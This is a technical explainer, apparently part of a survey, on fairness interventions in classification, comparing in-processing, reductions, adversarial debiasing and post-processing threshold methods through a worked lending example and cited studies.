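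The result of a penalty can also jump for another reason. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimizing $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit. If the developer turns the limit into a penalty, any coefficient below 1 gives $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and any coefficient above 1 gives $x=0$, which keeps $\sin x$ further below the limit than necessary. No coefficient gives the right answer, which lies in between. This can happen whenever the problem is non-convex (roughly, when its trade-off curve bends away from the point where both quantities would be lowest), and training a neural network is usually non-convex.

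### Reductions: a series of weighted problems

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary ones that existing software can solve. They allow random mixtures of classifiers from the start. If $Q$ is a mixture, the problem is

$$\min_{Q}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\sum_k\lambda_k\le B}\;\; \text{error}(Q)+\sum_k\lambda_k\big(\gamma_k(Q)-\epsilon_k\big)$$

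where $\gamma_k$ measures the disparity that constraint $k$ limits and $\epsilon_k$ is the amount the developer allows. For demographic parity there are two constraints per group, which keep its acceptance rate from going too far above or below the overall rate.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the penalties $\lambda_k$ fixed, it converts them into a loss for each possible decision about each person in the training data, and a standard learner finds the classifier with the lowest total loss. Then it measures that classifier's disparities and raises the penalties on the constraints it violates. After enough rounds, an equal mixture of all the classifiers so far is close to the best solution. For the example lender, the classifiers would switch between the two lopsided rules as the penalty moved above and below 0.05.

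For a given $\lambda$, the reductions approach is equivalent to weighting the training examples. When $\lambda$ is 0.05, the weights in A are 0.9 for people who repaid and 1.1 for people who defaulted, and the other way round in B. The reweighing formula gave this lender 0.893 and 1.136, which are in the same proportion as the weights for a $\lambda$ of 0.06. That is just past the jump, so reweighing reversed the gap. Reweighing fixes the weights before training, whereas the reductions approach adjusts them in response to the model the learner produces. Agarwal and colleagues argue that pre-processing often leaves substantial unfairness because it is typically meant to produce one dataset that works for every learner.

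Besides the allowed disparity $\epsilon_k$, the developer sets three numbers:

- $B$ caps the sum of the prices. A low cap can leave constraints unsatisfied, since the violation on the training data may be as large as $(1+2\nu)/B$.
- $\nu$ is the tolerance at which the algorithm stops.
- $\eta$ is the size of each price adjustment.

For demographic parity, the algorithm stops within $16B^2\ln(2m+1)/\nu^2$ rounds, where $m$ is the number of groups. Halving the tolerance $\nu$ therefore quadruples this limit, while adding groups raises it only slightly.

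The method covers many criteria, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It can't enforce calibration, because each constraint must compare averages over fixed sets of people, and calibration groups people by the classifier's own output. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, lists the toolkit version as compatible with any learner that makes yes-or-no predictions. It also notes that the gap between two groups can be twice the bound the developer enters, so a setting of 0.05 allows a gap of ten percentage points.

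For organizations that can't or won't use a randomized classifier, Agarwal and colleagues suggest trying a grid of weights on fairness violations and keeping the single classifier with the best trade-off. On test data, this did about as well as the randomized classifier. With two groups, demographic parity requires searching over only one weight. With four groups, it requires three and equalized odds requires six, which they consider too computationally demanding.

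They also emphasize that the finished classifier doesn't need the group attribute. They didn't test this advantage in their experiments, because they gave the attribute to every method as a feature to keep the comparison fair. It would be of very little use in the lending example, where group A has 200 more people than B with a score of 0.8, and B has 200 more with a score of 0.2. A rule that uses only the score can equalize acceptance rates only by treating those two scores alike, which limits its accuracy to 52%, compared with 69% for a group-aware rule.

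Real datasets contain proxies for group membership, which narrow this difference. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) presents an in-processing method that produces different thresholds for different groups without receiving the group attribute. This helps accuracy but raises legal and ethical questions about what "group-blind" means.

### Adversarial debiasing

The third mechanism trains two models at once. In the version by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, a predictor estimates the outcome, and an adversary tries to work out the person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary can do no better than guessing from the groups' sizes, the output carries no information about the group. With $L_P$ and $L_A$ as the losses of the predictor and the adversary, the two objectives are roughly

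$$\text{predictor: }\min\; L_P-\alpha L_A \qquad\qquad \text{adversary: }\min\; L_A$$

The actual update to the predictor's weights has one more term. Let $g_P$ and $g_A$ be the gradients of $L_P$ and $L_A$ with respect to those weights, meaning the directions in which each loss rises fastest. Each training step then moves the weights in the opposite direction to

$$g_P-\frac{g_P\cdot g_A}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A-\alpha\,g_A$$

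The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The second removes the part of that change which would affect the adversary's loss, so improving accuracy can't help the adversary. The third makes the adversary's task harder, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly.

The fairness criterion depends on the adversary's inputs. An adversary that receives only the prediction enforces demographic parity. If it also receives the true label, it enforces equalized odds, because the predictor then has to remove only the group information that the label doesn't already contain. To enforce equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people with the favorable label. The method works with any model trained using gradients, and the group attribute can be continuous, such as age.

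In a small simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the predictor uses two features, group membership and a measurement that tends to be higher in one group. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.7. Training with the adversary gives the measurement a weight of 0.6 and group membership a weight of −0.6, and the negative weight cancels that group's average advantage on the measurement.

They then trained a model for equalized odds between men and women on the census income data. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences in error rates were small enough to be due to chance. However, the gap in true positive rates narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more high-income men, an effect known as leveling down. Of the 3,256 high-income men in the test data, the model identified 2,062 before the intervention and 1,840 after it. Of the 590 high-income women, it identified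 325 before and 327 after.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method achieves the chosen criterion if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough. The proof also relies on assumptions about the shape of the losses that they acknowledge neural networks usually don't satisfy. Their own models often drifted towards demographic parity when the target was equalized odds. They fixed this by increasing $\alpha$ and reducing the predictor's step size throughout training, but still called the method "hard to get right and often touchy".

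### When training optimizes the wrong quantity

A penalty on acceptance rates is hard to use in most modern training, which makes many small changes to a model, following whichever direction reduces the loss. A small change usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the acceptance rate stays the same. Developers therefore replace the acceptance rate with a smoother quantity. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) does this with convex functions, which are easier to optimize. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls the difference between the substitute and the real criterion the "surrogate-fairness gap". This gap tends to be larger for substitutes without an upper limit, such as the covariance between group membership and distance from the threshold. The covariance gives someone far above the threshold much more weight than someone just above it,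 although each is one acceptance.

In the lending example, a model can satisfy the zero-covariance constraint exactly and still accept the two groups at very different rates. Zero covariance requires the groups to have the same average score. The averages are 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B, so a group-aware model that minimizes squared error under this constraint subtracts 0.06 from every score in A and adds 0.06 to every score in B. Both averages are now 0.5. But people in A who had 0.55 now have 0.49, and people in B who had 0.45 now have 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts 40% of A and 60% of B.

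Other substitutes have little to do with acceptance rates. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict income for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, with a limit on the difference in average loss between white and non-white people. Of the four constrained algorithms, the one that best satisfied this limit did not improve demographic parity. Its disparity score on the test data was 0.103, compared with 0.098 for ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the algorithm put accuracy ahead of the constraint, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that it met the constraint best.

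A simpler explanation is that equal losses don't imply equal acceptance rates. The example lender has a 30% error rate in both groups, so it would already satisfy a limit on the difference in error rates, even though its acceptance rates differ by 20 percentage points.

The other three algorithms improved demographic parity. One of them lowered the disparity score to 0.083, while the share of wrong predictions rose from 20.9% to 22.3%.

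### Whether the practical costs have come down

Adversarial training still seems unreliable. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares it with two penalties on the census income data. The adversarial models had an average demographic parity gap of 16.3 points (± 7.5), compared with 2.1 points for the paper's own penalty, and they were also less accurate. People promoting a new method have little reason to tune its rivals carefully, so these results may understate what an expert could achieve with adversarial training, but they probably reflect what a team without an expert would get.

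The strength of the adversary remains difficult to set. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) warns that a low $\alpha$ leaves the bias in place. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) reports that too high a weight caused problems in a recommender system. With a weight of 0.001, its measure of demographic parity roughly doubled and overall utility fell by only 2.1%. With a weight of 0.1, training became unstable, and both accuracy and fairness were worse than at 0.001. Some recent designs require more tuning. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing between several treatments, combines an adversary with a covariance penalty and so has two strengths to set.

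There has been more progress on penalties. Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit $\epsilon$ and letting the price adjust during training:

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\text{gap}-\epsilon)\big\}$$

The penalty rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once the model is within it. One test required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed penalties brought the average within a percentage point of the target, whereas 15 of 20 values of $\eta$ did. Adjusting the penalty added 5% to the training time in that test and less than 2% in another. By contrast, finding a suitable fixed penalty can take several complete training runs, and took seven in one example.

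Neither timing test involved fairness between groups, but Kliachkin and colleagues got a similar result when they limited differences in loss between five marital-status groups. A fixed penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms, but only after careful tuning.

Adjustable penalties can oscillate, and they would for the example lender, because its gap is always either 20 points too high or 20 points too low for parity. The reductions approach handles this by keeping the whole mixture of models, while a developer who keeps only the last model gets a rule that misses parity by 20 points. A model that meets its limit on the training data may also exceed it on new people. Kliachkin and colleagues know of no algorithm guaranteed to converge for neural networks with this kind of constraint.

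The reductions approach is more predictable but takes more computing. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found that it took about ten times as long to fit as the gradient-boosted trees it used as its base learner. Each new target also needs a new run, so comparing ten values of $\epsilon$ would take roughly a hundred times the computing time of one ordinary model. This hardly matters for a credit model that trains in a minute, but it matters a great deal for a large model or one that the organization has to revalidate after every retraining.

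Developers can avoid retraining the main model by training a small second model to correct its outputs. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) does this with adversarial debiasing. The developer still has to train the corrector and choose the adversary's strength, but doesn't need access to the original model's internals.

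## The case for adjusting the outputs

Post-processing separates prediction from the fairness decision. The developer trains the most accurate model available without considering fairness, and the organization then chooses score thresholds that satisfy its fairness criterion. Cruz and Hardt recommend this approach: "Take the best available unconstrained model and optimize over group-specific thresholds." They trained more than 11,000 models on tabular data, and none clearly achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and error-rate gaps than this method.

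The main attraction of adjusting the outputs is that the fairness choice becomes a small, visible rule. Anyone can see from a pair of thresholds how much easier it is for one group to get a loan, while few people outside the development team could say what a penalty coefficient of 0.05 does to applicants. The law restricts explicitly different thresholds for different groups in some settings. If the organization later prefers another criterion, it can change the thresholds without retraining the model.

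The calculation also needs little data. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the version that most later work builds on. Their method uses only aggregate counts of the people in each group with each combination of score and outcome. For a new applicant, the rule needs only the score and the group, so one program can adjust any model that produces scores. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of medication for opioid addiction, suggests that adjusting outputs may suit clinics with few resources, since they can keep their existing models and workflows.

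### Equal opportunity by lottery

With a single threshold of 0.5, the example lender accepts 76.8% of applicants who would repay in group A and 61.4% in group B. Moving the threshold for everybody doesn't close this gap, because A's true positive rate stays at least 11 points higher at every useful cut-off. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a test of corrections to vendor-controlled early warning systems, reports a similar result for a method that tunes a single threshold. Even when fairness had most of the weight, the method settled near 0.5 and essentially reproduced the original decisions.

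Group-specific thresholds give each group its own cut-off. Suppose the lender keeps its rule for A and loosens it for B. B has 440 would-be repayers, so a rate of 76.8% means accepting about 338 of them. The lender already accepts 270, so it needs about 68 more. The next applicants in line are the 200 with a score of 0.45, of whom 90 would repay. Accepting all 200 would add too many repayers, so the lender accepts each with a probability of 67.9/90, or about 0.754.

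| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 60% | 40% | 55.1% |
| True positive rate | 76.8% | 61.4% | 76.8% |
| False positive rate | 38.6% | 23.2% | 38.0% |
| Expected accuracy | 70% | 70% | 68.5% |

Overall accuracy is about 69.2%, the highest possible here under equal opportunity. Nobody in A loses a loan, and about 151 more people in B get one, though about 83 of them would default.

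The lottery is awkward because two applicants from B with identical records and a score of 0.45 can receive different decisions purely by chance, while an applicant from A with the same score never gets a loan. Hardt and colleagues show that when the score is finely graded, equal opportunity requires only one fixed threshold for each group and no lottery.

A lender that dislikes lotteries could accept all 200 people. Tuned weights can also produce this rule, which accepts 60% of each group with 69% accuracy but puts B's true positive rate 5 points above A's. The lottery makes the true positive rates match exactly and adds about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy, which seems a poor reason to reject people at random.

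Some developers may not realize that their fairness tool assigns some outcomes at random. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's tool for setting group-specific thresholds. Otherwise identical runs produced different results because the tool was making random draws. Fixing the random seed made the runs repeatable, but the draws are still just as arbitrary for the people whose outcomes depend on them.

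Having the score makes a large difference. If a vendor supplied only its yes-or-no decisions, the most accurate way to reach equal opportunity would be to randomly reject about 120 of the 600 people accepted in group A. Accuracy would drop to 67.4%, and nobody in group B would benefit.

### Equalized odds and the overlap of ROC curves

Equalized odds is harder because one adjustment has to match two error rates. The standard construction uses ROC curves. (The name, "receiver operating characteristic", comes from signal processing.) An ROC curve shows the false positive rate and the true positive rate that a score produces at every possible threshold. The example lender has these points:

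| Lowest score accepted | A: false positive, true positive | B: false positive, true positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18.2%, 57.1% | 7.1%, 36.4% |
| 0.55 | 38.6%, 76.8% | 23.2%, 61.4% |
| 0.45 | 63.6%, 92.9% | 42.9%, 81.8% |
| 0.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

On a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom, a higher curve means that the score separates repayers from defaulters better. Choosing randomly between two neighboring thresholds gives a point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Decisions that ignore the score fall on the diagonal from 0% to 100%. The lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal by mixing such decisions with a threshold rule.

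Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must therefore lie under both curves. Hardt and colleagues choose the point with the lowest expected cost on the upper edge of the area where the two regions overlap. They then find a rule for each group that produces that point. A mixture of two thresholds is always enough. The lender accepts everyone above the higher threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one and draws lots for the people in between.

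In the lending example, the best point is where the curves cross, at a false positive rate of 30.8% and a true positive rate of 69.2%. To reach it, the lender randomly accepts 61.5% of A's applicants who score 0.55 and 38.5% of B's applicants who score 0.45. Accuracy is 69.2% in each group, almost the same as under equal opportunity, but this time 77 people in A lose loans and 77 in B gain them.

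If group B's ROC curve is lower than group A's everywhere, equalized odds requires the lender to make worse decisions about A than the score allows. In the extreme case, the score can't distinguish repayers from defaulters in B at all, so B's curve is the diagonal and the lender has to ignore the score in A too.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores to estimate how much each criterion would cost a lender. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. A lender with a single threshold for everybody earned 99.3% as much as the most profitable lender, which could use a different threshold for each racial group. Lenders earned 92.8% as much under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. These figures are more useful for ranking the criteria than for forecasting profits, because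 the researchers counted default on any account, which is much more common than default on a new loan. They chose this measure partly because it makes the differences between the criteria easier to see.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarizes proofs that group-specific minimum score thresholds are optimal for demographic parity and for equal true positive rates. Predictive parity, which requires accepted people in each group to repay at the same rate, can instead require a maximum score. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2023), in *Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, show that the best rule for the decision maker may be to refuse a group's most promising members, which lowers the repayment rate among those accepted to match the other group's. They point out that this achieves fairness between groups by treating people within one group unfairly.

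### A linear program for a tolerated gap

Exact equality is often more than an organization wants. Cruz and Hardt allow each error rate to differ between groups by up to $r$, and find the cheapest rule with a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. If $n_g^-$ and $n_g^+$ are the numbers of defaulters and repayers in group $g$, and $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ are the costs of a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection, the problem is

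$$\min\;\sum_g \Big[c_{FP}\,n_g^-\,\text{FPR}_g + c_{FN}\,n_g^+\,(1-\text{TPR}_g)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad |\text{FPR}_a-\text{FPR}_b|\le r,\quad |\text{TPR}_a-\text{TPR}_b|\le r \quad\text{for every pair of groups,}$$

with each group's pair of rates inside the region under its own ROC curve. Setting $r=0$ gives equalized odds, and $r=1$ removes the fairness constraint. The unknowns are just a few rates per group, so a developer can try many tolerances without training another model.

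The groups no longer have to share a point, so each can stay closer to its own best threshold. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, a tolerance of 5 percentage points removed the need for randomization. The example lender's scores are too coarse for that, but the same tolerance would shrink its lotteries. The lender would refuse about 52 of A's applicants with a score of 0.55 and accept about 52 of B's with a score of 0.45, and its accuracy would be 69.5%.

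### Close calls and ordered lists

Reject-option classification changes only decisions near the threshold, where the model is least certain. *BiMi Sheets* describes the version in IBM's toolkit, which gives the favorable decision to everyone in the disadvantaged group within a band around the threshold, and the unfavorable decision to everyone in the advantaged group within that band. Changing these decisions adds fewer errors than changing decisions further from the threshold. If a lender accepts an applicant with a 0.45 chance of repaying instead of rejecting them, expected errors rise by 0.1, compared with 0.6 for an applicant with a 0.2 chance.

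This is a group-specific threshold rule under a different name. If the band extends a distance $\delta$ on either side of 0.5, the thresholds are $0.5+\delta$ for A and $0.5-\delta$ for B, the same pair that a penalty of $\lambda=\delta$ produces during training. It therefore has the same problem as the penalty, which is that the example lender's gap in acceptance rates reverses once $\delta$ passes 0.05.

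Benítez-Peña and colleagues suggest that reject-option methods naturally support individual fairness, the principle of treating similar people alike, because they adjust one decision at a time. That may be true of versions that consider how similar people are, but the basic version gives opposite decisions to two people with the same score if they belong to different groups.

The developer also has to specify which group is disadvantaged, and software can get this wrong. Two of the six implementations in *Fairness Theatre* identified that group by its size, and for one attribute they directed the corrections at the group that was already ahead.

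Other systems produce an ordered list, such as job candidates for a recruiter to read from the top. Re-ranking changes the order of the list after the model has scored everyone. A simple method sets a minimum share for a group, then fills the list from the top. It gives each position to the highest-scoring person left, unless that would put the group below its minimum, in which case it chooses the highest-scoring person left in that group.

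For example, suppose the top six candidates, in order of score, belong to groups A, A, B, A, A and B, and B must have at least 40% of the places at every point in the list, rounded down to a whole number. The first four places already comply. The first five must include two people from B, so the last two candidates swap places. Nobody passes a higher-scoring member of their own group, and a recruiter who reads only five names now sees two people from B instead of one. The minimum has to apply at every position because a quota for the whole list could leave everyone from B at the bottom.

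### Dependence on good scores and labels

All these adjustments rely on knowing how the score relates to outcomes in each group, which can be hard to establish. Even with 1,000 past applicants per group, sampling error means the right lottery probability could be anywhere from just under a half to 1. The lender also has no repayment records for the people it refuses, though a lottery would begin to provide some.

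Narla's study covered 21 combinations of models and prediction tasks. In 14 of them, acceptance rates initially differed between groups by more than 20 points. Setting thresholds for demographic parity narrowed the gap in nine of the 14. Four of the five failures came from very small groups, including a single Native American defendant, and disappeared when Narla excluded groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data.

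The fifth failure came from setting thresholds on the same records used to train the model. The model, a random forest, had fit those records perfectly, so its scores looked far more reliable on them than they were on new people. The gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points. Choosing thresholds on separate records reduced it to less than one point. The dataset had only 395 students, so the exact figures mean little, but any model that fits its training data too closely could cause the same problem.

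Narla also found that the thresholds widened the gap in three of four cases where it started below 5 points, and recommends checking the original gap before intervening. That is sensible advice, but the evidence that fairness thresholds harm nearly fair models is weaker than it looks, because the program also chose thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, an objective the original models did not use. In the agricultural loan data, one model's gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points, while the share of businesses it predicted would default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%. A model that flags almost no businesses can't have a large gap, so the new objective alone might explain the increase.

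Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Baumann and colleagues report that post-processing can handle several kinds of bias in simulated data, but struggles when the recorded label is a biased measure of the real outcome. The employment bureau that counts every hire as a success could equalize its true positive rates and still define a good candidate as someone companies had chosen.

Adjusting thresholds also cannot improve a poor score. Hardt and colleagues reply that equalized odds gives organizations a reason to improve the score themselves. The group whose outcomes are hardest to predict limits how accurate a lender's decisions can be for everyone, so the lender profits from finding features that better predict that group's outcomes. This incentive works only if the lender cannot drop the criterion when it becomes expensive. They recommend the adjustment only when an organization can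 no longer invest in better features and data.

### Methods that limit the number of changes

An organization that has already validated a model may want to change as few of its decisions as possible. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, build this into post-processing. They find target error rates for each group, start from a rule with group-specific thresholds and add as little extra randomness as they can to reach the targets. In one version, the probability of accepting a person with features $x$ in group $g$ becomes

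$$(1-\lambda_g)\,q_g(x)+\lambda_g\,p_g$$

where $q_g(x)$ is the probability under the threshold rule. With probability $\lambda_g$, the system ignores the score and tosses a coin that comes up "accept" with probability $p_g$.

Jiang and Dobriban aimed to keep the gaps between groups in acceptance rates, both error rates and predictive parity to about 5 points. They report changing only about 6% of decisions in the COMPAS data and 3% in census income data, but they count changes from the rule with group-specific thresholds, not from the original model. Accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on COMPAS and from 79% to 69% on the income data. A model can't lose 10 points of accuracy unless at least 10% of its decisions change, so the share of the original model's decisions that changed must be higher than the reported figures. The coin toss can also affect anyone, including people with the highest scores.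 Jiang and Dobriban suggest that future work restrict it to part of the population.

Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, count changes from the original model. They train a small network that gives each person a multiplier $r(x)$ for the original score $f(x)$, expressed as log-odds:

$$\operatorname{logit} g(x) = r(x)\cdot\operatorname{logit} f(x)$$

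One method adjusts a model's score by multiplying its log-odds by a learned multiplier. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.5, so if that is the decision threshold, a decision changes only when the multiplier is negative. Training penalizes multipliers that differ from 1 and uses an adversary to make the new score fairer. In one COMPAS example, changing 8% of decisions raised the ratio between the two groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.60 to 0.78 and lowered accuracy from 66% to 62%.

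The method doesn't need the group attribute at decision time, and the network is simple enough for a reviewer to see which features drive the changes. But it needs each person's features as well as the score, and a developer has to balance four competing goals. It is a hybrid of post-processing and in-processing that relies on adversarial training.

*CAFP* (2026) needs neither the group attribute nor the tuning. It averages two predictions for each person, one for each value of the attribute. This removes the attribute's direct influence but leaves any proxies in place. It would not change the example lender's score, which never used the attribute.

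## Does the stage limit what can be achieved?

Summaries of the field usually report that in-processing gets the best results. Ferrara describes the standard view that training for accuracy and fairness together typically achieves the best trade-off, while pre-processing methods often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy they will lose. If the stage causes this difference, a data owner who can't change the model has to accept a worse trade-off. But the difference could also come from the methods researchers have tested, in which case a better pre-processing method might remove it.

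### One best rule for every stage

In theory, the best possible trade-off between accuracy and the gap in acceptance rates doesn't depend on the stage. Wilms and Heitz prove this for all methods that decide from the same features. Suppose a lender accepts someone from group B with a 0.5 chance of repaying and rejects someone else from B with a 0.7 chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves B's acceptance rate unchanged and raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4. The lender can keep swapping until everyone it accepts in B is at least as likely to repay as everyone it rejects, which amounts to using a threshold. The same argument applies to group A. So for any gap in acceptance rates, the most accurate rule is one threshold for each group, and no way of cleaning the data or training the model can be more accurate. The example lender can reach at most 69% accuracy with no gap.

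The proof covers criteria that compare one quantity between groups, such as the acceptance rate or the true positive rate, but not equalized odds, which compares two quantities.

Zeng and colleagues work out where the thresholds lie. For demographic parity, if $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the groups' shares of all applicants, the thresholds are

$$H_A=\frac12+\frac{t}{2s_A}\qquad\qquad H_B=\frac12-\frac{t}{2s_B}$$

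where $t$ is just large enough to bring the gap down to the level the lender allows. With groups of equal size, the thresholds move the same distance. If B made up only 10% of applicants, its threshold would move nine times as far as A's, because each decision has a larger effect on a small group's acceptance rate.

Post-processing can apply these thresholds directly. Zeng and colleagues show that pre-processing and in-processing can produce the same decisions without changing the usual threshold of 0.5. For pre-processing, the developer gives a group's positive examples (the borrowers who repaid) a weight of $1-H$ and its negative examples a weight of $H$. Among people in that group with a true repayment probability of $\eta$, the weighted share who repaid is

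$$\tilde\eta=\frac{(1-H)\,\eta}{(1-H)\,\eta+H\,(1-\eta)}$$

This is above one half when $(1-H)\eta > H(1-\eta)$, which simplifies to $\eta > H$. A model that fits the weighted data and accepts everyone above 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as a model that fits the original data and accepts everyone above $H$. Duplicating and dropping records in the same proportions, as Zeng and colleagues do, has the same effect.

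Suppose the example lender leaves A's data unchanged and sets $H=0.4$ for B. For B's applicants with a score of 0.45, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and the second term in the denominator is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. The weighted probability is 0.27/0.49 = 0.551, so the lender accepts them.

For in-processing, the developer leaves the data unchanged but sets the loss for a wrong acceptance in B at 0.4 and for a wrong rejection at 0.6. Accepting someone with a score of 0.45 then has an expected loss of 0.22, and rejecting them 0.27. These are the same two numbers as before, so the decision is the same.

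| Score in B | Weighted probability | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of rejecting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.273 | 0.32 | 0.12 | reject |
| 0.45 | 0.551 | 0.22 | 0.27 | accept |
| 0.55 | 0.647 | 0.18 | 0.33 | accept |
| 0.8 | 0.857 | 0.08 | 0.48 | accept |

Whichever of the three stages the lender intervenes at, it accepts 60% of each group with 69% accuracy. The standard reweighing formula reverses the gap only because it fixes $H$ at each group's base rate, so the reversal is a fault in the formula rather than in pre-processing.

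Zeng and colleagues also checked the equivalence in a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. They generated the data so that logistic regression could express the best rule exactly. All three methods had an accuracy of 75.3% when the target gap in acceptance rates was 30 percentage points, 74.6% at 20 points, about 73.6% at 10 points and 72.2% at zero. At every target, the three methods were within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other. Each further 10-point reduction in the gap lowered accuracy by more than the previous one. Zeng and colleagues prove that for this kind of criterion, the accuracy lost per point of reduction never falls as the gap gets smaller.

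### What the equivalence requires

The equivalence depends on a model that estimates the probabilities accurately within each group, which requires enough data, enough flexibility and access to the group attribute. The basic theorem also assumes that almost nobody is exactly on a threshold. Otherwise, the best rule may have to decide at random for people on the threshold.

The developer also has to find the right $H$. In post-processing, this is a quick search over thresholds. With resampling or group-specific costs, the developer has to train a model, measure its gap, adjust $H$ and retrain. Zeng and colleagues shorten this for neural networks by adjusting $H$ 15 times during a single training run. Because the adjustment happens during training, their resampling, like tuned weights, doesn't suit a data owner who releases one dataset to unknown vendors.

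Releasing data for unknown purposes limits what pre-processing can achieve. The example lender's repaired scores, which have the same distribution in both groups, allow the best possible accuracy under demographic parity. But the repair removed information needed by a vendor who wants equal opportunity. Using only the repaired scores, that vendor can't get above about 65% accuracy, even with lotteries, while group-specific thresholds on the original scores give 69.2%. The 65% rule is also bizarre, since it rejects everyone with a repaired score of 0.5 but accepts about 60% of those with 0.325.

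*Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) provides some evidence that this limit matters in practice. It compares a new pre-processing method for data distributors with two in-processing methods, including the reductions approach. The in-processing methods tended to give better trade-offs, as the researchers had expected, because they directly adjust the final model's decision boundary. This result is more credible than most because researchers rarely report that rival methods outperform their own.

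Lack of access to the group attribute at decision time imposes a different limit, which applies equally to all three stages. Zeng and colleagues derive the best rule for this case too. For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, the rule accepts a person with features $x$ if their repayment probability exceeds

$$\frac12+t\,\big(2q(x)-1\big)$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that someone with those features belongs to A. If the features make it certain that a person is in A, the threshold is $0.5+t$, and if they make it certain that the person is in B, it is $0.5-t$. If they reveal nothing about the group, it stays at 0.5.

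This rule explains why the example lender's accuracy falls to 52% if it closes the gap using only the score. Scores of 0.45 and 0.55 are equally common in both groups, so their thresholds never move, although changing these decisions would reduce accuracy the least. Two thirds of the people with a score of 0.8 are in A, and two thirds of those with 0.2 are in B. No decisions change until $t$ reaches 0.9, when the thresholds for these two scores become 0.8 and 0.2 and the lender can treat both scores alike. Moving the intervention to another stage can't improve this accuracy, but better proxies for group membership can.

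Wilms and Heitz show the effect of proxies on the census income data. They ran an existing in-processing algorithm without giving it people's sex, then sorted people into 25 bands by estimated probability of a high income and calculated the share with a positive decision in each band. When the algorithm cut the gap in positive decisions to about 5 points, it was in effect using a lower threshold for one sex than for the other, although the cut-offs were blurred. Explicit thresholds for each sex gave a better trade-off throughout, even at the point of maximum accuracy. At that point the ideal thresholds are the same for both sexes and knowing a person's sex gives no advantage, so at least part of the shortfall came from the algorithm itself.

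### Starting from an imperfect score

Real scores are never exactly right, so it matters how much post-processing loses when it starts from an imperfect one. Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for both equalized odds and equal opportunity. They compare a learned score with the ideal score, which is each person's true probability given their features and group. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the shares of people whom the two scores put above the same cut-off, checking every cut-off separately for the repayers and defaulters in each group. Then

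$$\text{expected loss of the adjusted rule}\;\le\;\text{expected loss of the best fair rule}+2\sqrt2\,d$$

If the shares never differ by more than one percentage point, and each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the adjusted rule's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair rule. This is because a small $d$ means each group's ROC curve is close to the ideal one, so the region under both curves, where any equalized odds rule must lie, is nearly as large as it could be. The guarantee holds even if the learned score is wrong for many individuals, as long as the errors cancel out in these shares. But when $d$ is 10 points, the guarantee only limits the extra error to 28 points.

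Post-processing can fail badly when the score is far from ideal. Cruz and Hardt cite Woodworth and colleagues (2017), who constructed loss functions and predictors for which post-processing is not optimal.

A more extreme version of the earlier example with two application questions shows how this can happen. Groups A and B are the same size, half the applicants in each would repay, and the model can use the answer to only one of the two questions. The first question identifies repayers perfectly in A but is no better than a coin toss in B, so its overall accuracy is 75%. The second is right 70% of the time for both repayers and defaulters in each group. Ordinary training selects the first question. To satisfy equalized odds afterwards, the lender has to make its decisions about A as uninformative as those about B, and accuracy falls to 50%. Training with the constraint selects the second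 question and achieves 70%.

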